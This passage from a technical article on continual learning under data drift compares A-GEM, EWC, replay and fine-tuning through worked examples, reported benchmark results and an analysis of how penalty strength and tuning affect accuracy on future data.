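When g and g_ref agree, the constraint has no effect and A-GEM makes the same updates as fine-tuning. Slow drift should often produce such agreement, since an update that improves predictions for this month will usually improve them for last month too. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) found that when two tasks used digits rotated by angles less than 20 degrees apart, training on the second task alone also raised accuracy on the first. Frequent agreement between the gradients may partly explain why A-GEM didn't consistently beat fine-tuning on later data in Wild-Time.

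The gradients can also conflict because the world has changed. In the extreme case, the correct label has reversed and g_ref = −g. The formula then gives g̃ = g − g = 0, and the model learns nothing from the new batch. The same happens if g_ref is any negative multiple of g, because only its direction affects the projection. A memory gradient a hundredth as long as the new one can therefore block the whole update. With EWC, a large enough gradient from the new data can still move the weights despite the penalty.

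The one-weight classifier from the discussion of Fisher information shows how this could happen. Suppose it predicts label 1 with probability 0.99 for some input, and the correct label then changes to 0. The gradient on the new example is 0.99, while the gradient on the stored example, which still has the old label, is −0.01. A-GEM blocks the update, so the classifier keeps predicting label 1, whereas fine-tuning would correct the prediction.

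Real networks have many weights, so an update rarely conflicts with the memory in every direction. If new examples look different from old ones, a network may be able to learn the new rule without changing its predictions on stored examples. The memory also gains examples of the new rule as later slices arrive. But outdated examples can have a disproportionate effect on g_ref, because the model fits them badly. If the one-weight classifier gives an outdated label a probability of 0.1, that example's gradient has size 0.9. A still-valid example whose label gets a probability of 0.95 has a gradient of size 0.05, so it would take 18 of these to balance the outdated one. Mislabelled examples dominated Wiest's importance values for the same reason.

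The constraint is useful when the gradients conflict even though the old and new labels are both still correct, as on permuted MNIST. But the dot product can also be negative when the old labels are obsolete, and A-GEM applies the same constraint in that case.

### How replay differs from projection

Replay trains on the stored examples directly. In the version that Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues tested, each step combines a batch of new examples with an equally large batch from memory, so it follows the average of g and g_ref. In *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019) describe episodic-memory methods as using a weighted sum of the two gradients. Replay's weights are fixed, whereas A-GEM always gives g a weight of 1 and adds g_ref only when the two conflict, using just enough to cancel the expected rise in the old loss.

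For the two-weight example above, one step has these first-order effects, in multiples of η:

| Method | Gradient used | Change in new loss | Change in loss on memory batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | (3, −1) | −10 | +4 |
| A-GEM | (1, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| Replay | (1, 0) | −3 | +1 |

Replay lets the old loss rise slightly in this step but can lower it again later, whereas A-GEM never trains to reduce it. Once the model fits the new data perfectly, g is zero and A-GEM stops, however poorly the model does on the memory. Replay keeps training until the model reaches a compromise between the new data and the memory. In the reversed-label example, it would move the prediction from 0.99 to 0.5. This is worse than fine-tuning for the new label, but the model does respond to the change.

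Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, compared the methods on a sequence that resembles drift more than most benchmarks do. All five tasks used the same twenty broad categories from CIFAR-100, but each task showed a different kind of object from each category, such as a different type of fish. Final accuracy across the tasks was 35.9 per cent with fine-tuning, 36.1 with A-GEM, 48.6 with replay and 52.4 with joint training. The stored examples clearly contained useful information, but A-GEM gained almost nothing from them. These averages include old tasks, though, so they don't show which method would do best on a future one.

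A-GEM did better on digits rotated by 0, 80 and 160 degrees, reaching 65.2 per cent compared with 52.8 for fine-tuning, but replay reached 91.9. Hess and colleagues also tested the model on old tasks after every training step. The lowest accuracy on an old task averaged 21 per cent with fine-tuning, 33 per cent with A-GEM and 83 per cent with replay. The constraint evidently failed to prevent much of the forgetting it was meant to stop.

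Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's worry about overfitting was mostly unfounded. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues stored just ten examples from one task, one of each digit, and then trained on a second task. Training on those ten examples alone reduced accuracy on the first task from 85 to 40 per cent. When the network trained on them together with the second task's data, it memorised them perfectly but still did better on the first task than fine-tuning, at every rotation tested. The new data seems to have limited the overfitting. A-GEM, by contrast, did not learn even the stored examples perfectly.

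### Small memories and noisy batches

A small random batch gives only a rough estimate of the gradient on the old data. In a large network, this noise mostly weakens A-GEM's constraint rather than making it block updates at random. Suppose the network in the example has two more weights that affect neither loss. The new gradient is (3, −1, 0, 0) and the true old gradient is (−1, 1, 0, 0), but noise in the memory batch gives g_ref = (−1, 1, 2, 2). The dot product is still −4, but g_ref·g_ref has grown from 2 to 10, so the formula adds only 0.4g_ref. The new loss falls by 8.4η instead of 2η, and the true old loss rises by 3.2η, nearly as much as the 4η with fine-tuning.

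This may help explain why A-GEM did much worse with small memory batches. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues used batches of ten and found that A-GEM averaged 66 per cent on permuted MNIST with fifteen stored examples per class, 17 points below joint training. In the original experiments, with batches of 256 and 25 examples per class, it averaged 89 per cent, 6 points below joint training. Joint training scored 83 per cent in the small-batch study and 95 per cent in the original, so the set-ups differed in more than batch size.

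If the memory is small, even a batch of every stored example may give the wrong direction, because those examples may be unrepresentative. A larger memory gives a more accurate g_ref, but it can lower accuracy on recent tasks. In *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) increased A-GEM's memory on permuted MNIST from 25 to 100 examples per class. Accuracy on the first task rose from 84.6 to 87.4 per cent, but accuracy on the last task fell from 96.0 to 94.2. Average accuracy hardly changed, so for a model judged on recent data, the larger memory would have been slightly worse.

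### What the original experiments showed

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues tested A-GEM on four sequences of twenty tasks each: permuted MNIST; Split CIFAR, with five CIFAR-100 classes per task; Split CUB, with ten bird species per task; and Split AWA, with five animal categories per task, some of them repeated across tasks. They tuned each method on the first three tasks and then trained it on the other seventeen, going through the data only once.

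"Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM" measured learning speed as well as final accuracy. For each new task, it recorded accuracy before training and after each of the first ten batches, then averaged the results. The table lists this average as "early accuracy", with both measures in per cent.

| Benchmark | Measure | Fine-tuning | EWC | A-GEM | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | Final average accuracy | 47.9 | 68.3 | 89.1 | 95.3 |
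| | Early accuracy | 26 | 27 | 29 | – |
| Split CIFAR | Final average accuracy | 42.9 | 42.4 | 62.3 | 68.3 |
| | Early accuracy | 30 | 33 | 35 | – |
| Split CUB | Final average accuracy | 54.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| | Early accuracy | 29 | 29 | 30 | – |
| Split AWA | Final average accuracy | 30.3 | 33.9 | 44.0 | 64.8 |
| | Early accuracy | 21 | 26 | 29 | – |

A-GEM's final average accuracy was 8 to 41 points higher than fine-tuning's. It reduced the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 51 points to 6 on permuted MNIST, and from 25 to 7 on Split CIFAR. The stored examples could have supported better results. When Guo and colleagues added the two gradients with equal weight, which is close to replay, they beat A-GEM on all four benchmarks, by 1 point on permuted MNIST and 18 on Split CUB.

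The gains in early accuracy were much smaller, between 1 and 8 points. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues concluded that the methods they tested transferred little knowledge to new tasks, even when they had prevented forgetting. The largest gain was on Split AWA, where A-GEM didn't reduce forgetting. Tuning may account for part of that gain, since they selected a learning rate for fine-tuning there that was a tenth of A-GEM's, and a low rate is a disadvantage when each example appears only once.

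Hu and colleagues reported accuracy on the first and last tasks separately. On permuted MNIST, A-GEM reached 84.6 per cent on the first task, compared with 21.1 for fine-tuning, but 96.0 per cent on the last, compared with 96.2. On Split CIFAR, it gained 25 points on the first task and about 5 on the last, where results varied by about that much between runs. Split AWA was again the exception, with a gain of 11 points on the last task.

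Before any training on a given task, both A-GEM and fine-tuning had accuracy on it within about a point of a randomly initialised network's, on permuted MNIST and Split CIFAR alike. Permuted MNIST was never a good test of future learning. Split CIFAR isn't either, because each of its tasks has its own output layer, which is still untrained at that stage.

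## Why preserving the past can cost accuracy on the future

When data drifts, EWC, SI and A-GEM can make a model less accurate on new data by doing what they were designed to do. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The methods hold down the loss on old data.
2. What counts is performance on current or future data.
3. Under drift, the best weights for old data differ from the best weights for current and future data.
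4. The drift does not return to old patterns.
5. Protection brings no other benefit large enough to compensate.

If all five are true, protection keeps the model near weights that suit the wrong period, and fine-tuning does better. If one set of weights suits every period, protection is merely harmless. If old patterns return or old data is otherwise useful, protection may improve accuracy.

### Objections to the premises

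Continual learning methods are designed to preserve accuracy on old data. *To Retain or to Adapt?* treats most of them as approximations to joint training, which amounts to assuming that future data will come from the same mixture as past data. The methods often preserve old accuracy poorly, as A-GEM did on the rotated digits. When they do, they reduce accuracy on future data less, but only because they are closer to fine-tuning.

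Whether future performance matters most depends on the user. Yao and colleagues tested each model on the next few time slices, but a search tool for a newspaper archive has to handle headlines from every year. *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (2020) defines an optimal learner as one that avoids forgetting, so losing a rule counts as a failure even if the rule never applies again. It shows that such a learner generally needs a perfect memory of the past and has to solve an NP-hard problem, a kind for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

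Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) give direct evidence in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* that the best weights change over time. They trained copies of the language model T5, each on text from a single year or month, and subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights. The closer two periods were, the more similar their weight changes. The less similar the changes were, the worse a model trained on one year did on the other, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.87 in absolute value across three tasks.

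A large enough network may still fit both periods, in which case protecting the old one makes no difference to accuracy. When Nylund and colleagues trained one small T5 on all years of a political-affiliation task, it averaged 0.79 across the years on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The best single-year model averaged 0.71. The model trained on all years had an advantage, because it had several times as much data and was tested partly on old years, but the result shows that one set of weights can perform well on several years.

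*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* includes an experiment that comes closer to isolating the value of memory. Two networks learned permuted digits with replay, one with room for a million stored examples and the other for a thousand. The labels changed along with the pixels, so most old tasks were useless for later ones. The network with the smaller memory quickly forgot the old tasks, yet both networks were about equally accurate on incoming data. Spare capacity could therefore explain why a protective method ties with fine-tuning. Spare capacity can't help with cases like "neural network attack", where the best label for the same input has changed.

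Old patterns sometimes return. Nylund and colleagues trained 58 models on news from single months between 2012 and 2016, and tested each on every month. On average, a model's perplexity on its own month was 4.4 per cent below the mean for that month. It was about equal to the mean for the same calendar month in other years, and 0.8 per cent above the mean for all other months. The seasonal effect was therefore much smaller than the advantage of training on the right month. Attackers can also go back to old techniques, so there is a stronger case for preserving old knowledge in security systems.

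Even then, forgetting does little harm if the model can quickly relearn what it lost. The permuted-digit experiment, in which the first permutation recurs, tested this. When tasks lasted 2,000 training steps, a network that restarted from scratch at each change of task did clearly worse than one that kept its weights and memory. The gap was small when tasks lasted 20,000 steps, because relearning took up little of each task.

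The last premise is the most doubtful, because old data can help even if it is out of date. *To Retain or to Adapt?* compared joint training with restarting from scratch for each period on CLEAR, a set of photographs from 2004 to 2014 in ten slowly changing classes. With 3,000 training steps per period, accuracy on the current period, averaged over all of training, was 68 per cent with joint training and 47 per cent with restarts. With 12,000 steps, the figures were 73 and 64 per cent, and the two approaches were almost equally accurate by the end of each period. Old data mainly saved training time, and fine-tuning would keep part of that saving because it also starts from earlier weights. On five unrelated image datasets, joint training was less accurate than restarting, at 43 per cent compared with 47.

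The same work derives the point at which this benefit runs out. Old data gives a head start that reduces total loss by a fixed amount, but the bias it introduces adds a constant amount of loss at every step. If the head start reduces total loss by 300 units and the bias adds 0.1 units per step, joint training loses its advantage after 3,000 steps. Forgetting therefore works better when periods are longer and provide more new data.

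Retention may also help a model adapt. Researchers often test a model on the very next examples in a stream, which tend to resemble those it has just seen, so it can do well by exploiting the resemblance. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) removed this resemblance from the test and found that methods designed for retention then did very well.

### One drifting quantity

An example with one quantity shows how drift and noise trade off. Suppose the quantity rises by d every year, and each year's data gives an estimate of it with independent noise of variance s². After year t, we predict its value in year t + 1. The prediction's expected squared error is the square of its systematic error plus its variance due to noise.

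In this simplified form, fine-tuning keeps only the latest estimate. The quantity moves by d once more before the test, so the systematic error is d and the expected squared error is d² + s².

EWC becomes an average of all the years. Each year's loss is quadratic, with its minimum at that year's estimate x_t. Its curvature F is the same every year because the noise is. In the single-penalty form that Huszár derived, the penalty from the earlier years has curvature (t − 1)F and is centred on the previous result, m_{t−1}. EWC therefore chooses the m that minimises:

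½F(m − x_t)² + ½(t − 1)F(m − m_{t−1})²

Setting the derivative to zero gives m_t = ((t − 1)m_{t−1} + x_t) / t, which is the running average of all t estimates. The Fisher value is exact here and the penalty has its correct Bayesian weight, so a poor result can't be due to a bad approximation.

The average of years 1 to t corresponds to the middle of the record, year (t + 1)/2. This is (t + 1)/2 years before the test year. Averaging also reduces the variance of the noise to s²/t, so the expected squared error is:

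((t + 1)/2)² d² + s²/t

Real networks behave somewhat like this. Nylund and colleagues averaged the weights of two larger T5 models, one trained on the first year of the political-affiliation data and the other on the last. On the years in between, the averaged model reached an F1 of 0.78, compared with about 0.69 and 0.70 for the original models. The gains were generally greatest midway between the two years.

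The table gives the expected squared error when predicting the next year from ten years of data, with s = 0.2. In the last row, each new estimate gets a weight of 0.7 and the previous result a weight of 0.3. The first two columns are for steady drift. In the others, the quantity either moves 0.1 up or down at random each year or alternates between two values 0.1 apart.

| What the learner keeps | Steady, d = 0.1 | Steady, d = 0.01 | Random steps | Alternating |
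|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest estimate (fine-tuning) | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Running average (EWC) | 0.307 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| 0.7 on the newest | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.027 |

When the quantity rises by 0.1 a year, the running average lags 5.5 years behind and its error is six times that of fine-tuning. When the quantity rises by 0.01 a year, the lag adds little error and averaging removes most of the noise, so fine-tuning's error is almost six times that of the running average.

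The fast-moving quantity also shows why tests on old data favour methods that preserve the past. When tested on the nine years before the latest one, the running average has a mean squared error of 0.073, compared with 0.357 for the latest estimate.

Fine-tuning and averaging are equally good when d = 2s/√(t(t + 3)). After ten years, this break-even value is about 0.175s, or 0.035 with the values used here, and it falls as the record gets longer. At d = 0.1, averaging becomes worse than fine-tuning in year 3, and at d = 0.01 it becomes worse in year 39. Protection can therefore help at first and hurt later, even if the rate of drift stays constant.

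More data per year also lowers the break-even drift. The variance s² is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so a hundred times as many examples would reduce the break-even drift to a tenth. A testable prediction is that protection should hurt where change is fast relative to the noise in each slice, and help where change is slow or data is scarce.

When d is 0.1, a fixed discount on old estimates does better than either extreme. With a weight of 0.7 on the newest estimate, the result is about 1.4 years behind the test year and has a noise variance of 0.54s². Its error is 0.042, compared with 0.050 for fine-tuning. But the best weight depends on the speed of the drift, and at d = 0.01 this discount has three times the error of the running average. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* analyses a similar quantity that wanders at random around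 a fixed mean, and finds that the best weight on the newest observation is smaller when the quantity changes more slowly.

The two right-hand columns show how much fine-tuning's advantage depends on the drift continuing in one direction. In the alternating case, the latest estimate always comes from the wrong value, while the average lies halfway between the two. Random steps partly cancel out, so averaging is still slightly better than fine-tuning after ten years, but it is worse from year 13 onward.

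*To Retain or to Adapt?* reaches similar conclusions for models with many weights and quadratic losses. Over a long sequence of tasks, the best strategy is to train on all tasks so far if the optimal weights stay within a fixed region, on a limited window of recent tasks if they follow a random walk, and on the latest task alone if they move steadily in one direction. In simulations of the random walk, the best window shrank from 173 tasks when each task lasted one training step to 17 at 10 steps, 2 at 100 and 1 at 1,000.

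For steady drift, the result in the small example differs slightly from the analysis. At d = 0.1, averaging the last two years gives an error of 0.0425, which is lower than the error from using the latest year alone. The results differ because the analysis draws fresh training examples at every step, so old tasks are never needed to make up for a shortage of data.

Old data can also show the direction of change, even when the old values are a poor guide to next year's value. A straight line fitted to all ten estimates and extended by one year has an expected squared error of 0.019 whatever the value of d, less than half that of any estimate in the first column. EWC can't use this trend because it keeps the average of the estimates and discards their order.

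### Intransigence

Chaudhry and colleagues, who developed EWC++, use the word "intransigence" for a model's inability to learn something new. To measure it for task k, they train a reference model on all the data up to and including that task, and compute:

I_k = a*_k − a_{k,k}

Here a*_k is the reference model's accuracy on task k, and a_{k,k} is the continual learner's accuracy just after it has trained on that task. If the reference model scores 90 per cent and the learner scores 84 per cent, intransigence is 6 points.

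This measure can miss the problem under drift, because old data also makes the reference model less accurate on current data. In the example with steady drift, joint training and EWC both give the running average, so EWC would have no measured intransigence. Yet for the current year at d = 0.1, EWC's squared error is 0.207, compared with 0.040 for fine-tuning. A model trained mainly on the newest slice would be a better reference.

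In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) observed intransigence inside a network. They trained ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network, on a sequence of ImageNet tasks and tracked its internal responses to images from the first task. Strong EWC left these responses almost unchanged, and the network learned later tasks poorly. With replay, the responses kept changing, but the network remembered old tasks and learned new ones. A weaker EWC penalty might have let the network learn later tasks better.

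The next experiment added a penalty to replay that kept the model's responses to the first task's images near their original values. Accuracy on the first task stayed the same because replay alone had already preserved it. Accuracy on new tasks fell as the penalty grew stronger, because the added rigidity made them harder to learn.

### When forgetting is useful

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* argues that a learner should maximise its average reward over an indefinite future, using limited computation. By this standard, forgetting information that won't be needed again is not catastrophic, and remembering it may waste capacity. For example, a question-answering system for computer repairs can gradually forget an old computer model as people stop using it.

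In the same work, lost information counts as forgetting only if it would have improved later predictions and later observations don't supply it again. Its counterpart, implasticity, is the failure to take in new information that would have improved later predictions. For an ideal predictor with limited memory, the error due to missing information is exactly the sum of the two, and losing an obsolete rule adds to neither.

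Forgetting can be the best policy even when the rules that generate the data never change. Suppose a learner has to predict the next bit in a sequence where each bit differs from the last with a fixed but unknown probability. With unlimited memory, it could estimate this probability from the whole sequence. If it can store only a single bit, it should keep the latest one and forget everything before it.

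Small neural networks showed a similar effect in the permuted-digit experiment. As the hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units to 10, restarting at each change of task began to beat keeping the old weights and examples. At 10 units, the network that kept them became less accurate over time. But restarting also restored the network's ability to learn, so discarding old knowledge may explain only part of the advantage.

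*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) describes forgetting as part of how a learner takes in new information. In a reinforcement-learning agent, whose own actions keep changing the data it sees, forgetting rose and fell with the training loss. Both were high while the agent was learning something new and declined as it consolidated what it had learned.

Fine-tuning is still not an ideal way to forget, because training on new data can overwrite useful information as well as obsolete information. It is also rarely clear in advance which old information will be useful again.

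### Where the example is too simple

A fine-tuned network can retain much of what it learned from earlier data. Nylund and colleagues trained a small T5 month by month on two kinds of data. On political affiliation, performance on each year's data peaked when training reached the end of that year, then declined. On news text, perplexity kept improving on every year's data, including years already past, so there was little forgetting for a method that protects old knowledge to prevent.

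The best values of some weights in a network may also change faster than others. Suppose one weight follows the steady drift of 0.1 a year and another follows the drift of 0.01, and their errors add up. Fine-tuning both gives a total error of 0.090 and averaging both gives 0.314, but using the latest estimate for the first and the average for the second gives 0.057. EWC's importance values can't guide that choice because they don't measure how fast a weight's best value is changing.

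Squared error may exaggerate how much outdated weights harm a classifier. If they lower the predicted probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.7, the classifier still gives the right answer, so accuracy doesn't change. But near the decision boundary, a small lag in the weights can change many answers at once.

How much it hurts to protect old knowledge depends on how the network is set up as well as how fast the data drifts. *To Retain or to Adapt?* simulated two networks that could represent exactly the same linear functions but scaled their weights and learning rates differently. Training on old tasks did several orders of magnitude more lasting harm in one than in the other.

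The example also fixes EWC's penalty at its Bayesian weight. In practice, researchers tune the penalty's strength, λ, and lowering it moves the running average towards the latest estimate.

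## How penalty strength decides whether a method differs from fine-tuning

EWC and fine-tuning can get the same score on new data for two reasons. The penalty may have been so weak that both methods trained almost the same model. Or the penalty may have changed the model considerably, but its harm cancelled out its benefit.

Both kinds of tie with fine-tuning can occur in the example of the quantity that rises by 0.1 a year. Suppose a simplified EWC uses the same importance every year instead of adding it up, and that this importance equals the curvature of the new loss. With λ = 0.001, its estimate is almost identical to fine-tuning's, and both have an expected squared error of 0.050. With λ = 0.89, the error is also 0.050, because averaging removes almost two thirds of the noise variance but the estimate lags the test year by 1.9 years instead of one. At an intermediate λ of 0.36, the error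 falls to 0.042.

Scores on old data help tell the two cases apart. If EWC also ties with fine-tuning on old data, the penalty probably had very little effect.

### The arithmetic of λ

Take a single weight whose best value is θ_old for the old data and θ_new for the new data. If the new loss is quadratic with curvature h, EWC minimises:

½h(θ − θ_new)² + ½λF(θ − θ_old)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the value where the weight settles:

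θ = (h θ_new + λF θ_old) / (h + λF)

The weight therefore moves a fraction h/(h + λF) of the distance from the old optimum to the new one. With h = F = 1 and λ = 0.5, it moves two thirds of the way. If F is 0.01 instead, the same λ lets it move 99.5 per cent of the way, and λ would have to be 50 to stop it at two thirds.

Confident networks often have Fisher values this small or smaller. When the one-weight classifier is correct with 99 per cent confidence, its empirical Fisher is 0.0001, so stopping the weight at two thirds would require a λ of 5,000. *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* (2024) derives the same effect for networks with many classes. Training longer on a slice can therefore weaken the protection a given λ provides for that slice.

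When the Fisher value is small, the EWC penalty can also greatly understate the damage from a large weight change. Suppose the classifier's weight falls from 4.6 to 0, lowering the probability it gives the correct label from 0.99 to 0.5. The loss on the old example rises by 0.68, but with λ = 1 and the empirical Fisher, the penalty is only 0.001. The penalty is so small because it uses a quadratic approximation that holds only near the old weights, where the loss is almost flat.

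A method can score about the same as fine-tuning only because its penalty is too weak. On Split MNIST, van de Ven and Tolias (2018), in *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning*, reported an average accuracy of 85.5 per cent for EWC, 85.2 for fine-tuning and 99.1 for SI. They had chosen the penalty strength λ by a grid search on the test data, to give each method its best chance, but the search did not go high enough for EWC. They later added a footnote explaining that an extremely large λ would have brought EWC level with SI. In van de Ven's 2025 comparison of Fisher computations, EWC with the empirical Fisher did reach 99.1 per cent, using a network of the same size and the same number of training steps.

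The original λ search did find a useful value on permuted MNIST. When the model had to classify digits without being told which permutation applied, EWC reached 94.3 per cent accuracy and fine-tuning reached 78.5 per cent. Each Split MNIST task involves telling apart two digits instead of ten, which is easier, so the network was probably more confident there, and that would have made its Fisher values smaller.

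Strengthening a weak penalty can reduce forgetting without much loss of new learning. Liu and Chang trained a network on four tasks that combine pictures and text, once with ordinary EWC and once with their reversed outputs, which give larger importance values. Accuracy on the last task was 59.3 per cent with ordinary EWC and 59.4 with reversed outputs, while accuracy on the second task at the end of training rose from 52 to 67 per cent. They left the other settings unchanged, so the gain may come partly from a stronger penalty overall. These tasks also did not make earlier ones obsolete, whereas drifting data can make what a network learned earlier obsolete.

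### Why λ values are not comparable between papers

The same penalty can correspond to very different values of λ, depending on whether the code averages or sums over examples. Bayes' rule gives every example equal weight, whether old or new. If N_old is the number of old examples, N_new the number of new ones and F the average Fisher value, the total to minimise is:

(sum of the new losses) + ½ N_old F (θ − θ_old)²

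Most code averages the new loss, which amounts to dividing everything by N_new. The penalty strength then becomes λ = N_old / N_new, the ratio of old to new examples. After nine slices of 10,000 examples each, with a tenth slice of the same size arriving, the Bayesian λ is:

| | New loss averaged | New loss summed |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher averaged over old examples | 9 | 90,000 |
| Fisher summed over old examples | 0.0001 | 1 |

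All four settings produce the same model. If the code sums the average Fisher value of each slice, as online EWC does without decay, the sum is already nine times as large, so λ should be 1 when both are averaged. These values are approximate guides, and a smaller λ may work better under drift.

Some formulas multiply the penalty by ½ and others don't, so the same λ can produce penalties that differ by a factor of two. Van de Ven and Tolias use both forms in the same paper, with the ½ for EWC and without it for online EWC. How researchers compute the Fisher can matter far more, so van de Ven advises them to describe their method whenever they use EWC. The λ values used in Wild-Time are likewise not enough to judge how strongly its penalties acted.

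Published penalty strengths for SI include 0.1 on permuted MNIST and, in a study of brain-activity recordings, 0.5 and 1. The same study used 5 and 10 for online EWC. Searches over penalty strength are often narrow. In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) mostly tried values between 0.5 and 3, and did not test EWC. In *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024) tried three values for each regularisation coefficient. Ranges like these work if earlier experiments have established the right scale. For EWC on a new dataset, a search should extend from a λ so small that the method reproduces fine-tuning to one so large that the model almost stops learning.

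### How researchers choose λ

According to Lee and colleagues, researchers most often tune in hindsight. They train on the whole sequence with every candidate setting, then report the results of the one with the best average final accuracy over all tasks. Nobody can do this with a deployed model, because the later data doesn't exist yet. The average also includes every old task, so it favours a stronger penalty than a model needs for future data.

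Another option is to tune λ on held-out data from the latest slice. In the example with steady drift, the best λ is 0.70 for predicting the current year and 0.36 for predicting the next one, so this procedure chooses a penalty about twice as strong as the best one for predicting the next year. With much more data per slice, there would be little noise to average out, and the best λ would be close to zero for both years. Tuning would then effectively remove the penalty, so EWC would tie with fine-tuning.

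With λ = 0, EWC is the same as fine-tuning, so a search that includes λ = 0 can always select fine-tuning. If tuned EWC still does clearly worse than fine-tuning on future data, the search probably selected λ for accuracy on old data, or used validation data that poorly predicted performance on future data.

Tuning on an early part of the stream is more realistic. A-GEM's developers did this, and Li and colleagues used the first ten months of TiC-LM. EWC needs at least two slices for tuning because it applies no penalty on the first. Its importance values also accumulate, so a λ that works well early can make the penalty too strong later.

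Lee and colleagues compared hindsight tuning with four alternatives, including tuning on the first task only and tuning on each new task as it arrived. They tested five replay methods on standard image datasets divided into tasks with different classes. Compared with hindsight tuning, tuning on the first task lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on average when the model had to choose among all classes, and by 0.9 points when it knew which task each image came from. Tuning on the first task also takes much less computation. With 30 settings and ten tasks, it requires about 40 rounds of training on a task, compared with 300 for hindsight tuning.

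The settings did matter for DER++, one of the five methods, whose accuracy varied widely across the 90 combinations tested. But the first task was usually a good enough guide to the rest on these benchmarks. One exception was CORe50, a set of photographs of household objects, where DER++ scored 52 per cent with hindsight tuning and 46 with first-task tuning. Lee and colleagues point out that tuning on the first task would fail if that task were uninformative about later ones. Drift makes that more likely, especially if its speed changes.

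### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

Cha and Cho argue that hindsight tuning overstates how well methods work, and that many studies even tune directly on their test data. They propose tuning a method on one dataset and testing it on another with the same number of tasks and of classes per task. For each method, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, each with five class orders. The study took about 8,000 experiments.

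One test used two sets of 100 ImageNet classes, with no classes in common, and divided each set into ten tasks. FOSTER, which enlarges the network for new classes and then compresses it, ranked second of eight methods on the set used for tuning and sixth on the other, measured by accuracy averaged over the whole sequence. Its average accuracy fell from 72.0 to 68.4 per cent, while that of WA, an older method, rose from 69.5 to 72.9.

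The ranking by final accuracy changed much less. DER, which adds new network components for each task, came first on both sets, while FOSTER and another method swapped second and third place. The effect of realistic tuning on a ranking therefore also depends on the measure.

Another comparison keeps the test data fixed and changes only the tuning data. EASE, a method that adapts a pretrained image network, reached a final accuracy of 75.2 per cent on half of the ImageNet-R classes when its settings were tuned on the other half. It reached 67.2 per cent when they were tuned on bird photographs, which are less similar to the test data. A model on drifting data has to be tuned on past data, so the faster the drift, the less reliable the chosen settings are likely to be.

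Cha and Cho's results suggest that methods with more settings to tune are at a disadvantage, although their experiments did not include EWC, SI or A-GEM. Fine-tuning also needs a learning rate, but it has no penalty strength λ to tune.

### A penalty that acted without improving future performance

Peire, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Affect and Effect*, studied a case where the penalty had a clear effect. Their networks classified people's emotions from electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp. The recordings came from two datasets of people watching film clips, DREAMER (23 people, four emotion classes) and SEED (15 people, three classes). The researchers trained a small network on one person after another, making 30 passes through each person's recordings. They tested it on about a fifth of the people, whose recordings they had left out of training.

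Peire and colleagues compared fine-tuning with online EWC, SI and memory aware synapses (MAS), a related method that measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to each weight. They varied λ for each method and repeated the experiments with five random seeds. In the table, "mean accuracy" is accuracy averaged over the people learned so far, then over the whole sequence. "Change on earlier people" is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, since the network learned each person. The last column gives F1 on unseen people.

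| Dataset | Method | λ | Mean accuracy (%) | Change on earlier people | F1, unseen people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMER | Fine-tuning | – | 38.8 | −51.9 | 0.22 |
| | EWC | 5 | 44.0 | −24.4 | 0.25 |
| | SI | 0.5 | 40.7 | −30.8 | 0.23 |
| | MAS | 0.1 | 42.1 | −39.7 | 0.23 |
| SEED | Fine-tuning | – | 57.6 | −29.9 | 0.46 |
| | EWC | 10 | 58.1 | −14.3 | 0.44 |
| | SI | 1 | 58.6 | −19.3 | 0.43 |
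| | MAS | 0.5 | 59.4 | −20.9 | 0.42 |

EWC roughly halved the loss of accuracy on earlier people, so its penalty was strong enough to have an effect. But none of the methods consistently improved results on unseen people. They also did not significantly improve on fine-tuning in accuracy on people the network had yet to train on, measured relative to a randomly initialised network (p-values from 0.18 to 0.69). With only five seeds, these tests could have missed a small benefit.

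Forgetting fell partly because the networks learned less. As λ increased, they fitted each new person's data less well, which left less to forget. Importance also accumulated from person to person, and the weights moved less and less. With a strong penalty, the networks had nearly stopped learning from new people by the end of the sequence.

Peire and colleagues conclude that "no amount of tuning" can overcome the mismatch between preserving old knowledge and doing well on new people. Their sweep supports this for the networks and datasets they used, since tuning the penalty strength λ did not reliably make a method better than fine-tuning. However, lowering λ can always bring a method back to fine-tuning's performance.

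They also argue that early freezing makes the methods highly sensitive to the order in which they train on people, but the evidence for this is weaker. Across five orders, F1 on one unseen person in SEED ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 with EWC and from 0.40 to 0.59 with fine-tuning, and both averaged 0.48.

The shift in this study is between people, not over time. The people came in random order, so the first person's recordings were no more out of date than the last person's. In the example with one quantity, averaging over the past works well when values vary around a fixed mean, so data from many people could have helped with the next person. Peire and colleagues did not include joint training, which would have shown whether the earlier recordings had little value or the penalty methods failed to benefit from them.

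## Results on future data in the Wild-Time benchmark

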